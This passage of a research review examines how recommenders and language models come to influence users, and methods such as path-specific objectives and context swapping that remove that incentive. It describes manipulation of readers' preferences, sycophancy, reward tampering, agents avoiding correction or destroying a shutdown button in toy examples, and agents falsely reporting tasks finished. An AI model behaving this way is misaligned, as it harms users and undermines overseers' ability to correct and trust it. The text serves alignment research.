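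The researchers rotated twenty recommenders among twenty copies of the site, which all started with identical readerships. When combined with selection, swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers shifted. Without selection, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues had not expected the method to suit this simulation, because the readerships diverge and a recommender that has adapted to one must then predict the clicks of a quite different one. Farquhar and colleagues later offered another explanation.

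Swapping removes a reason to influence readers but, like a short horizon, doesn't prevent all influence. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing that reason to adding an incentive to keep preferences as they are, because they don't want to block natural changes, such as those caused by good arguments.

### Language models and the user's stated view

In a conversation, a language model's context includes the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Testers can edit this text and run the model again, which is far easier than swapping one group of readers for another. What they learn about influence depends on whether they edit the user's messages or the model's replies.

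The most common version of the test varies the user's opinion. *SWAY* (2026) counts a model as sycophantic if it would have answered the same content differently had the user taken another stance. It therefore uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stance. This separates the effect of social pressure from that of new evidence, which would be a good reason for a model to change its answer.

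*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) restricts the test to exam questions that a model demonstrably knows, meaning it answers correctly both before and after the answer options change places. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. In all three models tested, the rate was higher when the user stated the opinion over several rounds than when they stated it once.

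Both tests hold the context fixed and measure how a model responds to it. They can't detect whether the model shifted the user's opinion, because the testers wrote that opinion. If a chatbot talked a user into a false belief and later agreed with it, these tests could detect the agreement but not the persuasion.

### Language models and their own earlier words

Other tests change what the model appears to have said. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the first answer, yes or no, into the model's own turn and measured how much higher the log-odds of a second yes were after a first yes than after a first no. A difference of 1 could mean, for example, that the chance of a second yes is 62 percent after a first yes and 38 percent after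 a first no. Because the two conversations differ only in that one word, the word must have caused the difference. However, the model might not have given the forced answer by itself.

Planted mistakes have a similar effect on longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. After 100 turns, accuracy had fallen somewhat even with a perfect history, which is the effect of length alone. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected.

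*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a still simpler test, in which a model counted its own steps. Around step 100, the researchers added 10 to the count in its history. The false count persisted until the test ended at step 200 in all 20 runs. When the model also received an exact reminder from outside, it returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

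These experiments measure how strongly a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. An auto-induced shift also depends on how often the model makes such errors when nobody plants them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) includes both planted errors and a setting in which models make their own mistakes from turn to turn, and so shape their own context. To measure the harm from these mistakes, testers would compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after someone corrects its history.

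Removing a model's replies comes closer to that comparison. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models respond to real conversations from public chat logs, using either the full history or shortened versions of it. Replacing every earlier reply with a placeholder, while keeping all the user's messages, lowered the quality of answers only modestly. But in most of these tests, other systems had written the earlier replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tested model's effect on its own context.

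The researchers also examined how a model's earlier replies can harm its later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and later requested a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. An automated judge found similar faults in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3 percent. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies in the three most common categories, all 96 faults disappeared.

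That rules out conversation length as the main cause, but the result is less striking than it sounds, because a model can hardly copy a faulty line of code that is no longer in its context. The researchers also tried the filler only on replies the judge had already flagged, and some of those faults might have disappeared on a second attempt even without the filler.

Two of their other tests do detect a shift that the model caused. In one, they fed each model's own replies back into the conversation, and leaving those replies out often gave answers about as good as keeping them. In the other, models solved arithmetic problems whose details arrived over several turns, and removing their past replies recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. Some models had invented a detail early and built later steps on it. Both shifts are in the model's own inputs. The user's messages stayed the same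 in every version, so the tests can't show whether the replies changed the user.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, removed the user's and the model's earlier messages together. In a weighted sample of 180 conversations, 44.7 percent of answers to the final message differed enough to change what the user might do. This figure doesn't separate the effect of losing the user's instructions from the effect of losing the model's replies. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per version, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between two attempts. The study shows that the earlier conversation affects the answer, which is a reason to hold it fixed in tests, but it doesn't measure how much of that context the model created.

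### When the context is more than text

Models that act as agents, for example by editing files or sending emails, also change the world outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's record and the world separately. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, set the database to its state before or after the change, and edited the record so that the change appeared to have succeeded or failed. Two models then continued the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

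| | Database without the change | Database with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record reports failure | 45 | 38 |
| Record reports success | 28 | 49 |

The report of success subtracts 17 points when it is false and adds 11 when it is true, so no single figure can describe its effect. On the imaginary news site, by contrast, the order of the split made a difference of only one point.

Resetting a conversation therefore doesn't restore an agent's earlier context if its actions have left traces elsewhere. In a second experiment, the agent had already stored a wrong value. When the researchers rewrote the record to show the agent storing the right one, later success fell from 50 to 44 percent. When they left the error visible and added a note with the correct value, success rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length.

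The testers arranged the mismatches in the database experiment, so it measures the effect of a mismatch, not how often agents cause one. The source material for the second experiment gives some idea of how often they do. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 tasks finished, and in 393 of those the environment still held a wrong value that the agent had confirmed as set in its own record.

A change in the user is harder to isolate. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs during a conversation, found that its simulated user began to copy the model's formatting. The paper treated this as a nuisance and instructed the model to write more plainly. But it is a small example of a model changing the other party to a conversation, and a test with a scripted user would have missed it.

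Designers could test a chatbot for such changes by letting an old and a new version each talk with comparable groups of users for ten turns, then swapping the chatbots for the eleventh. If both versions earned higher ratings from the users who had been talking to the new one, something in those conversations had made high ratings easier to earn. The cause might be the conversation text or a change in the users. Starting a fresh conversation with the same users would help separate the two, because it removes the text but keeps any change in the users. Pakhomov and colleagues cite related work by Xiao and colleagues, who varied a model's memory and a simulated user's next question independently, since a wrong answer can affect what the user asks next.

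## Scoring actions as if the user's state had followed the baseline

Context swapping moves a recommender away from the readers it has changed, whereas Farquhar and colleagues leave it with the same readers and change how it is scored. During training, they score the recommender on the clicks it would have earned if its readers' preferences had followed a baseline, so it gains nothing from clicks it could win only by changing those preferences. They call this score a path-specific objective because it includes an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest.

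### Finding the path to block

To find the path they want to block, designers can draw a causal influence diagram, a chart of a decision in which each arrow stands for a direct effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that chooses posts and earns clicks. One arrow runs straight from the posts to the clicks, because what a reader clicks on depends on what she sees. Another route goes through her opinions:

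$$\text{posts} \to \text{reader's opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The diagram also includes her original opinions, from before she saw any posts. These opinions affect her later ones, but no arrow leads from the posts to her original opinions.

A system can have a control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its score. The reader's later opinions lie on such a chain, but her original ones don't. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but that benefit can't guide its play if no move would cause the resignation.

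Formally, there is a control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total score and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observes when it decides. On the left, the recommender shows its chosen posts to a reader who has the opinions she would have formed after seeing the posts $d$ instead. If this would change how often she clicks, the recommender's effect on her opinions matters to its score.

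Everitt and colleagues prove that no test using only the diagram's arrows can do better. If the diagram has no chain, no system that fits it has the incentive, and if it has one, at least one system that fits it does. The test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, and designers must already know which arrows to draw.

A system can also influence a variable without any control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing something else. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined incentives for influence more broadly, partly to include such cases. A path-specific objective removes only the control incentive, so its safety depends on the remaining side effects.

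### Subtle, manipulable and stable

Farquhar and colleagues designed the objective for delicate states such as political views, which are both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate influence). Political views are subtle because it may be wrong for a company to rank them at all. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers don't trust themselves to describe it or the law forbids them to act on it. A designer who rewards a trading program for moving a market price, for example, may be guilty of market manipulation. A state can also be subtle because the system could disable whatever was supposed to penalize the system.

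The objective makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if somebody presses the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also give the example of a program that makes users type a sentence before it deletes their files, which protects them from accidents but not from an intruder.

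No test can establish that a state is stable under every kind of ordinary behaviour, although one bad outcome is enough to show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. But a site that chooses most of what a person reads may differ from the conditions in which her beliefs have held up so far.

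### Why influence stops paying

The objective judges an action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the total reward if the system takes $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that it would have had after a default action $\bar a$. Those values are the same whichever action designers are judging, so no action can score better by improving them.

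In the diagram, this means deleting the arrows into the delicate state from both the system's actions and the rest of the world. Deleting only the arrows from the actions would still allow indirect influence. For example, a front page could persuade a reader to subscribe to a crime newsletter, which could then change her interests. With both kinds of arrows deleted, no chain runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the test finds no control incentive. Experiments generally can't measure this score over more than one step, so designers have to calculate it in a simulation.

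A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's 2021 critique of an earlier version of this idea, gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post 40 percent of the time, but after reading one, she clicks on every later panda post.

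| Five suggestions | Clicks the site should expect | Clicks if her opinion of pandas never changed |
|---|---|---|
| All cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows the user pandas, which get more clicks only because showing them changes her opinion. A path-specific recommender scores its options as if her opinion had stayed at its original value, so it shows her cats.

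A penalty could produce the same choice only if it subtracted at least 1.03 clicks for the change. The path-specific objective needs no such weight, because it leaves out the clicks gained through influence instead of penalizing the influence itself. This also makes it more permissive. Suppose the user clicked on pandas 60 percent of the time from the start. With her opinion held fixed, five pandas would be worth 1.38 clicks, so the path-specific recommender would show them and she would become devoted to pandas anyway. A large enough penalty would still prevent that.

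The objective also gives the system no reason to keep people as they are. If a friend talked the user into liking pandas, a system with a penalty might try to talk her out of it, depending on its baseline. A path-specific recommender would gain nothing by doing so and could serve her new taste instead.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone. The long way is worth 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way is worth 10 points, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into a river, which earns no points in itself.

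An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. In a case this simple, designers could just penalize pushing, and Farquhar and colleagues use an 11-point penalty for it when judging the agents. The path-specific agent never receives that penalty. It values each action as if the person will stay where he is now. While he is on the path, the short way is worth nothing to the agent, whatever it does first, so it takes the long way.

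The researchers also tested an agent that takes a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. The person's present position is then the river, which makes the short way worth 10, so the agent takes it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with the 11-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person in, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
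| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random mistakes | Takes the short way only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues often consider this flexibility desirable, because an agent that went the long way round an empty path would lose reward without helping anyone. But the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river, and it wouldn't protect him if pushing were useful in itself. If the push itself earned 2 points, say because it saved the agent from slowing down, the path-specific agent would count those points and push him in. It would then take the short way, even though it hadn't pushed him in order to clear the path.

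### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues ran a harder test on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers come to like the topics they see and loyal readers visit more often. They treated readers' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The recommenders still learned from ordinary clicks, but the selection among them used scores recalculated with readers' preferences set to a baseline.

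The experiments compared three baselines. One kept preferences at their starting values, and another used the preferences readers would have developed under a random recommender. The third assumed that each reader's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step. Across 100 runs with different random starting conditions, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random-recommender baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

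The small tradeoff is encouraging, but it is partly due to the setting. The researchers could read every reader's preferences directly and calculate the baseline from the simulation's own rules. The three baselines may also have given similar results only because preferences in the simulation change slowly and simply. If people changed a great deal on their own, a baseline fixed at the start would differ much more from one updated as they change.

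In this simulation, none of the baselines stopped readers' preferences from drifting, since even a random recommender changes them. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing readers the same favourites. Removing the incentive to influence these preferences therefore doesn't protect them from change.

The rerun also suggests why context swapping had disappointed Krueger and colleagues. At first it appeared to work, because moving to a new readership at every step slowed the recommenders' learning, and poor recommenders cause little drift. But learning from many readerships also kept them from fitting too closely to any one (regularisation). They eventually became more accurate than the others, and preferences drifted further than with no intervention.

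Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons why swapping is an imperfect substitute for a baseline. Each recommender eventually returns to the same copies of the site, so it can still benefit from its earlier influence, though less than it would without swapping. Swapping also scores a recommender on readers with a quite different history, whereas a proper baseline starts afresh from the readers' present state at each decision.

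### When a side effect looks like manipulation

Drift in the simulation is gradual and easy to foresee. It would be worse if the posts that most interest a reader, given her current beliefs, would also radicalise her. A path-specific recommender would have no incentive to radicalise her, but it would still do so by showing her those posts for the clicks they get today.

Armstrong and Gorman make a related argument with a mobile game in which a system chooses opponents for new players. Two swords work equally well, but one is flashier and costs more. Players initially know that the swords are equivalent, but a player who loses to someone with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and buys it. Suppose the system is rewarded only for what a player would buy if she still ranked the swords as she did at the start. With that ranking, she would buy the cheaper sword, so the system gains nothing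 by matching her with an owner of the flashy one.

But a match also teaches the player about the game, and the score still counts purchases that result from that knowledge. If the matches that teach her most also distort her ranking most, the system will choose those matches for what they teach and still distort her ranking. Armstrong argues in the discussion below the post that such a system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating her.

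Everitt agreed that a variable isn't safe just because the system has no control incentive over it. His team renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Designers could treat the player's knowledge as delicate too. But the commenter with the panda example notes that each further path they block makes the system less able to do its job.

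### Earlier proposals in the same form

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same idea. They differ in which state they protect and what value they substitute for it.

| Proposal | State it protects | Value used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | An estimate of her original preferences |
| Current reward function | The system's own reward function | Its present form |
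| Counterfactual reward function | The system's own reward function | The form it would have taken under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that delivers a supervisor's approval | Its state after a separately drawn action |
| Ignoring a channel | Any variable designers choose | Its value after a separately drawn action |

Everitt and colleagues proposed the frozen preference model for their recommender. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, and nothing it does to the real reader changes that model. The model has to predict what the reader would have clicked on originally, but ordinary click records also reflect the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered alone. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that this leaves far less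 useful data.

The next two proposals concern reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by changing how the score is calculated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid where an agent should collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

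An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no use for those tiles, but it still avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour. If it plans as if no correction were coming, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Freezing a state can therefore give a system a reason to protect the frozen value, unless designers also remove that state's effect on the system's later choices.

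The counterfactual version scores actions with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Under that policy, the user would have corrected the mistake, so the agent collects diamonds. However, such an agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It may also go too far in finding out what she would have wanted, for instance by interrogating her.

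*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on background facts about the environment. The paper warns that if people can modify the process while the system is running, the system can almost certainly rig it. Designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as asking a person.

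*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the agent draws two actions from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor for approval of the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback so that everything receives approval, the approval goes to the other action, which didn't cause the corruption. Training therefore doesn't single out tampering for reward. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own.

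### Ignoring a shutdown button

The last proposal in the table lets designers choose any variable for the system to ignore. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. Let $B$ be the variable that the system should ignore and $C$ the outcome, with value $U(C)$. Taylor draws one action, $A$, from the system's current policy $d$ to determine $B$, and another, $A'$, from a candidate policy $d'$ to determine everything else:

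$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\left[U(C)\right], \quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)), \quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

The notation $do$ means setting the variable to a given value. A policy is optimal if no candidate scores better against the $B$ that the policy itself produces.

Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button, which people press if it makes ten paperclips.

| Action | Is the button really pressed? | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed |
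|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button and shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make nine | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would then score better. If it always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down would score better. The solution is to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. Both actions then have an expected score of 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

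The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real score is always zero, because it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when doing so gets the button pressed. Destroying the button would have earned a real score of 9. A system that does well against an imagined state can do badly against the real one, and the difference is largest where the outcome depends most on the real state.

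A comment on the post describes another weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether somebody presses the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. Paperclips are worth 2 if the button is pressed, and staples are worth 1 if it isn't. An agent that used the coin would average 1.5. Taylor's agent always makes paperclips and averages 1, because its imagined button depends on a separate toss, independent of the coin it sees. A baseline that freezes the button would have the same problem, but Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline avoids it if the coin is part of the present state, because the forecast starts from that state.

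### Later uses, including language models

Later work has mostly borrowed parts of this approach. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents in two small games using a path-specific objective, which left out the effect of an agent's signal on the other player's decision. In one game, a weak player can avoid an attack by pretending to be strong, and the agent learned to be honest. In the other, the agent knows a number that its partner has to guess, and it earns points only through the partner's guess. There the agent learned nothing, because the objective left out the effects of honest advice as well as deception. A method that checked each policy for deception and replaced only the deceptive ones found the best honest policy in both games.

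*MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to a training method that rewards one step at a time and adds an overseer's approval of that step's longer-term merits. When the agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the state and rewards of that step but not over any later ones. This blocks more than a path-specific objective does, because it removes the incentive to influence any later state, not just the delicate ones. The agent can still have an incentive to influence the user within the current step, for example to sway the user's immediate rating of a chatbot's reply if that rating is the reward.

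Researchers have used related methods with language models to keep irrelevant factors from affecting a score or an answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to make a reward model insensitive to features such as a reply's length. Ideally, designers would compare each reply with an otherwise identical one of a different length, but such pairs are very hard to write. The method instead requires part of the model's representation to be statistically independent of length, which is necessary for this insensitivity but doesn't guarantee it.

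*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) comes closer to scoring against a baseline, although it changes a model's answers at inference time and not its training reward. The method first runs the model on a version of the prompt with the user's pressure removed and any real evidence left in. It then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing the part of the model's internal activity that carries the answer with the corresponding part from the first run, so that the answer can respond to evidence but not to pressure.

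The test used puzzles with a known correct probability, in which a user's disagreement counts as evidence only if the puzzle describes the user as reliable. Without the intervention, pressure changed the answers of a model with about seven billion parameters 77 percent of the time. With it, the model resisted pressure and followed evidence in essentially all of 300 test cases. With a version that needs no second prompt, the model resisted pressure 73 percent of the time and followed evidence 97 percent of the time. Training a model only to resist pressure made it ignore evidence almost completely.

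The near-perfect result depends on removing the pressure from the prompt, which is easy in these puzzles but hard when a user argues and insists in the same sentence. Yang and Yeung's method also protects the model from the user's influence, whereas a recommender needs a method that protects the user from the system's influence. Yang and Yeung can rewrite the prompt and run the model again. To keep a chatbot from benefiting by swaying a user, designers would need to know how she would have responded without its influence, but they can't return her to her earlier state and repeat the conversation.

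## How errors in the user simulator distort the checks

Most of these checks depend on a user simulator, a model that predicts what people would choose and how they would change under a policy they have not experienced. Carroll and colleagues need one to calculate their penalty before deployment, and Farquhar and colleagues need one for their policy baseline. A control group of real people can sometimes supply the baseline instead, but only once the system is in use.

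### Errors on both sides of the comparison

A simulator's errors enter the check twice, because it forecasts the reader both under the recommender and under the baseline. Write $S_\pi$ and $S_0$ for her true interest in crime stories in the two cases, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\varepsilon_0$ for the errors in the forecasts. The estimated induced shift is

$$(S_\pi + \varepsilon_\pi) - (S_0 + \varepsilon_0) = (S_\pi - S_0) + (\varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon_0).$$

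In the earlier example, the reader's interest reaches 0.80 with the recommender and would have reached 0.52 with random stories. If the simulator predicts both figures 0.05 too low, the errors cancel and the estimated shift is still 0.28. But if it predicts 0.70 and 0.57, the estimated shift is 0.13, less than half the true one, even though neither prediction is off by more than 0.10. A simulator that knows little about how the two policies differ is prone to this second kind of error, because it tends to predict average behaviour under both, which makes the recommender look harmless.

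### How small errors add up

Errors also accumulate over time, because each predicted click becomes part of the history the simulator uses to predict the next one. A standard measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for any history, the simulator's predicted distribution for the reader's next step is within $e$ of the true distribution in total variation.

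Now imagine a real and a simulated reader who start with the same history. As long as their histories agree, one can pair their next steps so that they differ with a probability of at most $e$. The chance that the two have parted by step $t$ is therefore at most

$$1 - (1 - e)^t \le te,$$

and the two distributions can differ by no more than that. With an error of 0.02 per step, the limit after ten steps is 0.18 exactly, or 0.2 by the simpler formula. A forecast of average interest on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be off by as much as 0.2, and the difference between two such forecasts by 0.4. That is more than the 0.28 the designers were trying to measure. After 50 steps, $te$ reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

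This bound is a worst case, since errors may cancel, or fade if people's tastes return to a settled level. However, designers can easily underestimate $e$. The bound depends on the error on histories that the new recommender will produce, but designers can only use the logs to measure the error on histories that earlier recommenders produced. If the error is 0.02 on the old histories but 0.10 on the new ones, the ten-step bound rises from 0.18 to 0.65.

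### An estimate that hid most of the shift

Carroll and colleagues measured the effect of these errors in their 2022 experiments. They trained long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty, either directly on artificial users or on a simulator learned from those users' logs. They then scored each recommender twice, once using the true rules for how the users' preferences changed and once using the learned simulator. Each cell in the table gives the true score, then the estimate. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

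| True score / estimate | No penalty, trained on users | Penalised, trained on users | No penalty, trained on simulator | Penalised, trained on simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 / 5.58 | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.40 / 6.49 | 5.48 / 5.78 |
| Value under initial preferences | −0.08 / 1.28 | 6.21 / 5.57 | −1.24 / −0.80 | 5.61 / 4.94 |
| Value under natural preferences | −1.09 / 2.05 | 4.57 / 3.88 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 4.43 / 4.41 |
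| Summed score | 6.33 / 8.91 | 16.05 / 14.87 | 3.36 / 7.17 | 15.52 / 15.15 |
| Departure from natural preferences | 8.58 / 3.53 | 0.71 / 1.54 | 8.23 / 5.01 | 1.05 / 1.37 |

Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates preserve the ranking. The penalised recommender beats the unpenalised one on both the true and the estimated scores, whichever way the two were trained. But for the recommenders trained on users, the estimated gap in the summed score is 5.96, 39 percent smaller than the true gap of 9.72.

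The simulator's error is largest for the unpenalised recommender trained on users, which is the one the check most needs to catch. The simulator estimated the value of those users' picks under natural preferences at 2.05 instead of −1.09, as if they would have liked the items anyway. It therefore estimated a departure of 3.53 when the true figure was 8.58, while overestimating the penalised recommender's small departure. A site that investigated only estimated departures above 4 would have missed the unpenalised recommender.

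The third column suggests that much of the error came from the baseline. For that recommender, the simulator was off by 0.09 on engagement and 0.44 on the value under initial preferences, but by 3.31 on the value under natural preferences. The last value depends on estimates of how each user would have drifted from her initial preferences. Those estimates were also the least accurate when Carroll and colleagues tested their networks.

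### Recommenders unlike those in the logs

Part of the explanation may be that the logs contained nothing like a recommender that steers users. In half of the logged histories, the recommender pointed each narrow slate in a direction picked at random from 36 on the circle of tastes. If each draw was independent, the chance that all ten slates in a history pointed within 30 degrees of 270, the region with the highest reward, was about one in 13 million. So in the logs, a push in one direction was usually followed by a push in another. A recommender that drives everybody to one spot produces different histories, and the simulator had to extrapolate how users would respond to them. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates can be less accurate when a new recommender shifts the data strongly.

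At least their logs covered the baseline well. On a heavily personalised site, the forecast for random stories could easily be the less accurate of the two.

### Wrong assumptions about choice

A simulator can also fail because its choice model is wrong, even with plentiful logs. Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving the network incorrect values of $\beta$, the number that sets how consistently users pick what they value most. The network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference when $\beta$ was moderately wrong, but did worse with larger errors. This is mildly reassuring, but the choice model still had the correct form, and the test measured the accuracy of predicted preferences rather than of the penalties that designers would calculate from them.

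A wrong $\beta$ distorts a baseline check most when the user's consistency changes. Suppose a reader values crime stories 0.35 more than other stories, with or without the recommender, but the recommender makes her click more consistently, so that $\beta$ rises from 1 to 4. On a page that is half crime stories, her share of crime clicks rises from 59 to 80 percent. Designers who assume that $\beta$ is always 1 will conclude that the value has risen from 0.35 to 1.39 and report a large induced shift in taste, although her taste hasn't changed. The same assumption could hide a real shift if her taste grew stronger while her clicking became more erratic.

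### Training that exploits the simulator's mistakes

Training on a simulator also rewards behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a site simulates 100 equally good recommenders, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the site picks the recommender with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 possibilities.

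A penalty doesn't prevent this, since the simulator calculates the penalty too. If the simulator underestimates how much a type of story changes readers' tastes, training will favour that type, and the recommender will influence people in the ways the check is worst at detecting.

The effect is visible but mild in the 2022 table. In both pairs of recommenders, the simulator gave a higher score on the training objective to the recommender trained on the simulator than to the one trained on the users themselves, although the true scores were the other way round. For the unpenalised pair, the simulator estimated engagement at 6.49 for the simulator-trained recommender and 5.58 for the user-trained one, but the true figures were 6.40 and 7.49. For the penalised pair, it estimated the summed score at 15.15 and 14.87, but the true figures were 15.52 and 16.05. Training on the simulator therefore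 lowered true engagement by 15 percent in the first pair and the true summed score by 3 percent in the second. These recommenders could choose among only six slates, which left little room to exploit the simulator's errors. A recommender on a real site, which can arrange thousands of stories in any order, has much more room to do so.

A path-specific objective is less exposed to simulator errors in one respect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for estimating the delicate state's imagined value will sometimes be inaccurate, but all of these methods still remove the incentive to control that state. With a bad estimate, the recommender optimizes for a wrong picture of the reader, but it still gains nothing by changing the reader.

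### What experiments cannot reveal about a path-specific score

More data would reduce many of these errors, but no experiment can measure everything that a path-specific score over several steps depends on. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that this problem arises when the action affects a variable that leads to the score along two paths, one that designers want to count and one that they want to ignore.

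Suppose a front page affects whether a reader subscribes to a crime newsletter. The newsletter's links bring clicks directly, but the newsletter also increases her interest in crime, which the designers treat as delicate. To score a new front page, the designers have to count the links she receives because she subscribed, while setting her interest to what it would have been under the default page. They therefore need to know whether the same reader would have subscribed under each page.

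Suppose that half of all readers subscribe under either page, and that a subscriber clicks one link if the newsletter would also have raised her interest under the default page, and no links otherwise.

| Who subscribes under the two pages | Path-specific score per reader |
|---|---|
| The same readers | 0.50 clicks |
| Readers whose two decisions are unrelated | 0.25 clicks |
| Entirely different readers | 0 clicks |

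If each reader were randomly assigned to one of the pages, half of each group would subscribe in all three cases. A larger experiment would measure these rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many readers would subscribe whichever page they saw. Showing one reader both pages wouldn't help either, because the first would already have affected her by the time she saw the second.

Designers can calculate the score if they add an assumption. Farquhar and colleagues mention counterfactual independence, under which the two decisions are unrelated and the score here is 0.25. They note that designers can assume this in a simulated environment, and that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower bounds instead. But if the assumption is wrong for real readers, designers can't discover that from any experiment of this kind.

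### How well language models simulate users

Many designers now use a language model as the simulator. They describe a person to it and ask it to respond as that person would, but the model may introduce its own errors about how people behave.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested 11 models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Given a user's profile, history and current situation, each model had to predict what the user did next, such as liking a video or buying a product. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, while three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a smaller sample of the same tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Real users responded positively less than 10 percent of the time, and simulators such as Qwen3-235B overestimated engagement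 by 40 to 60 percent.

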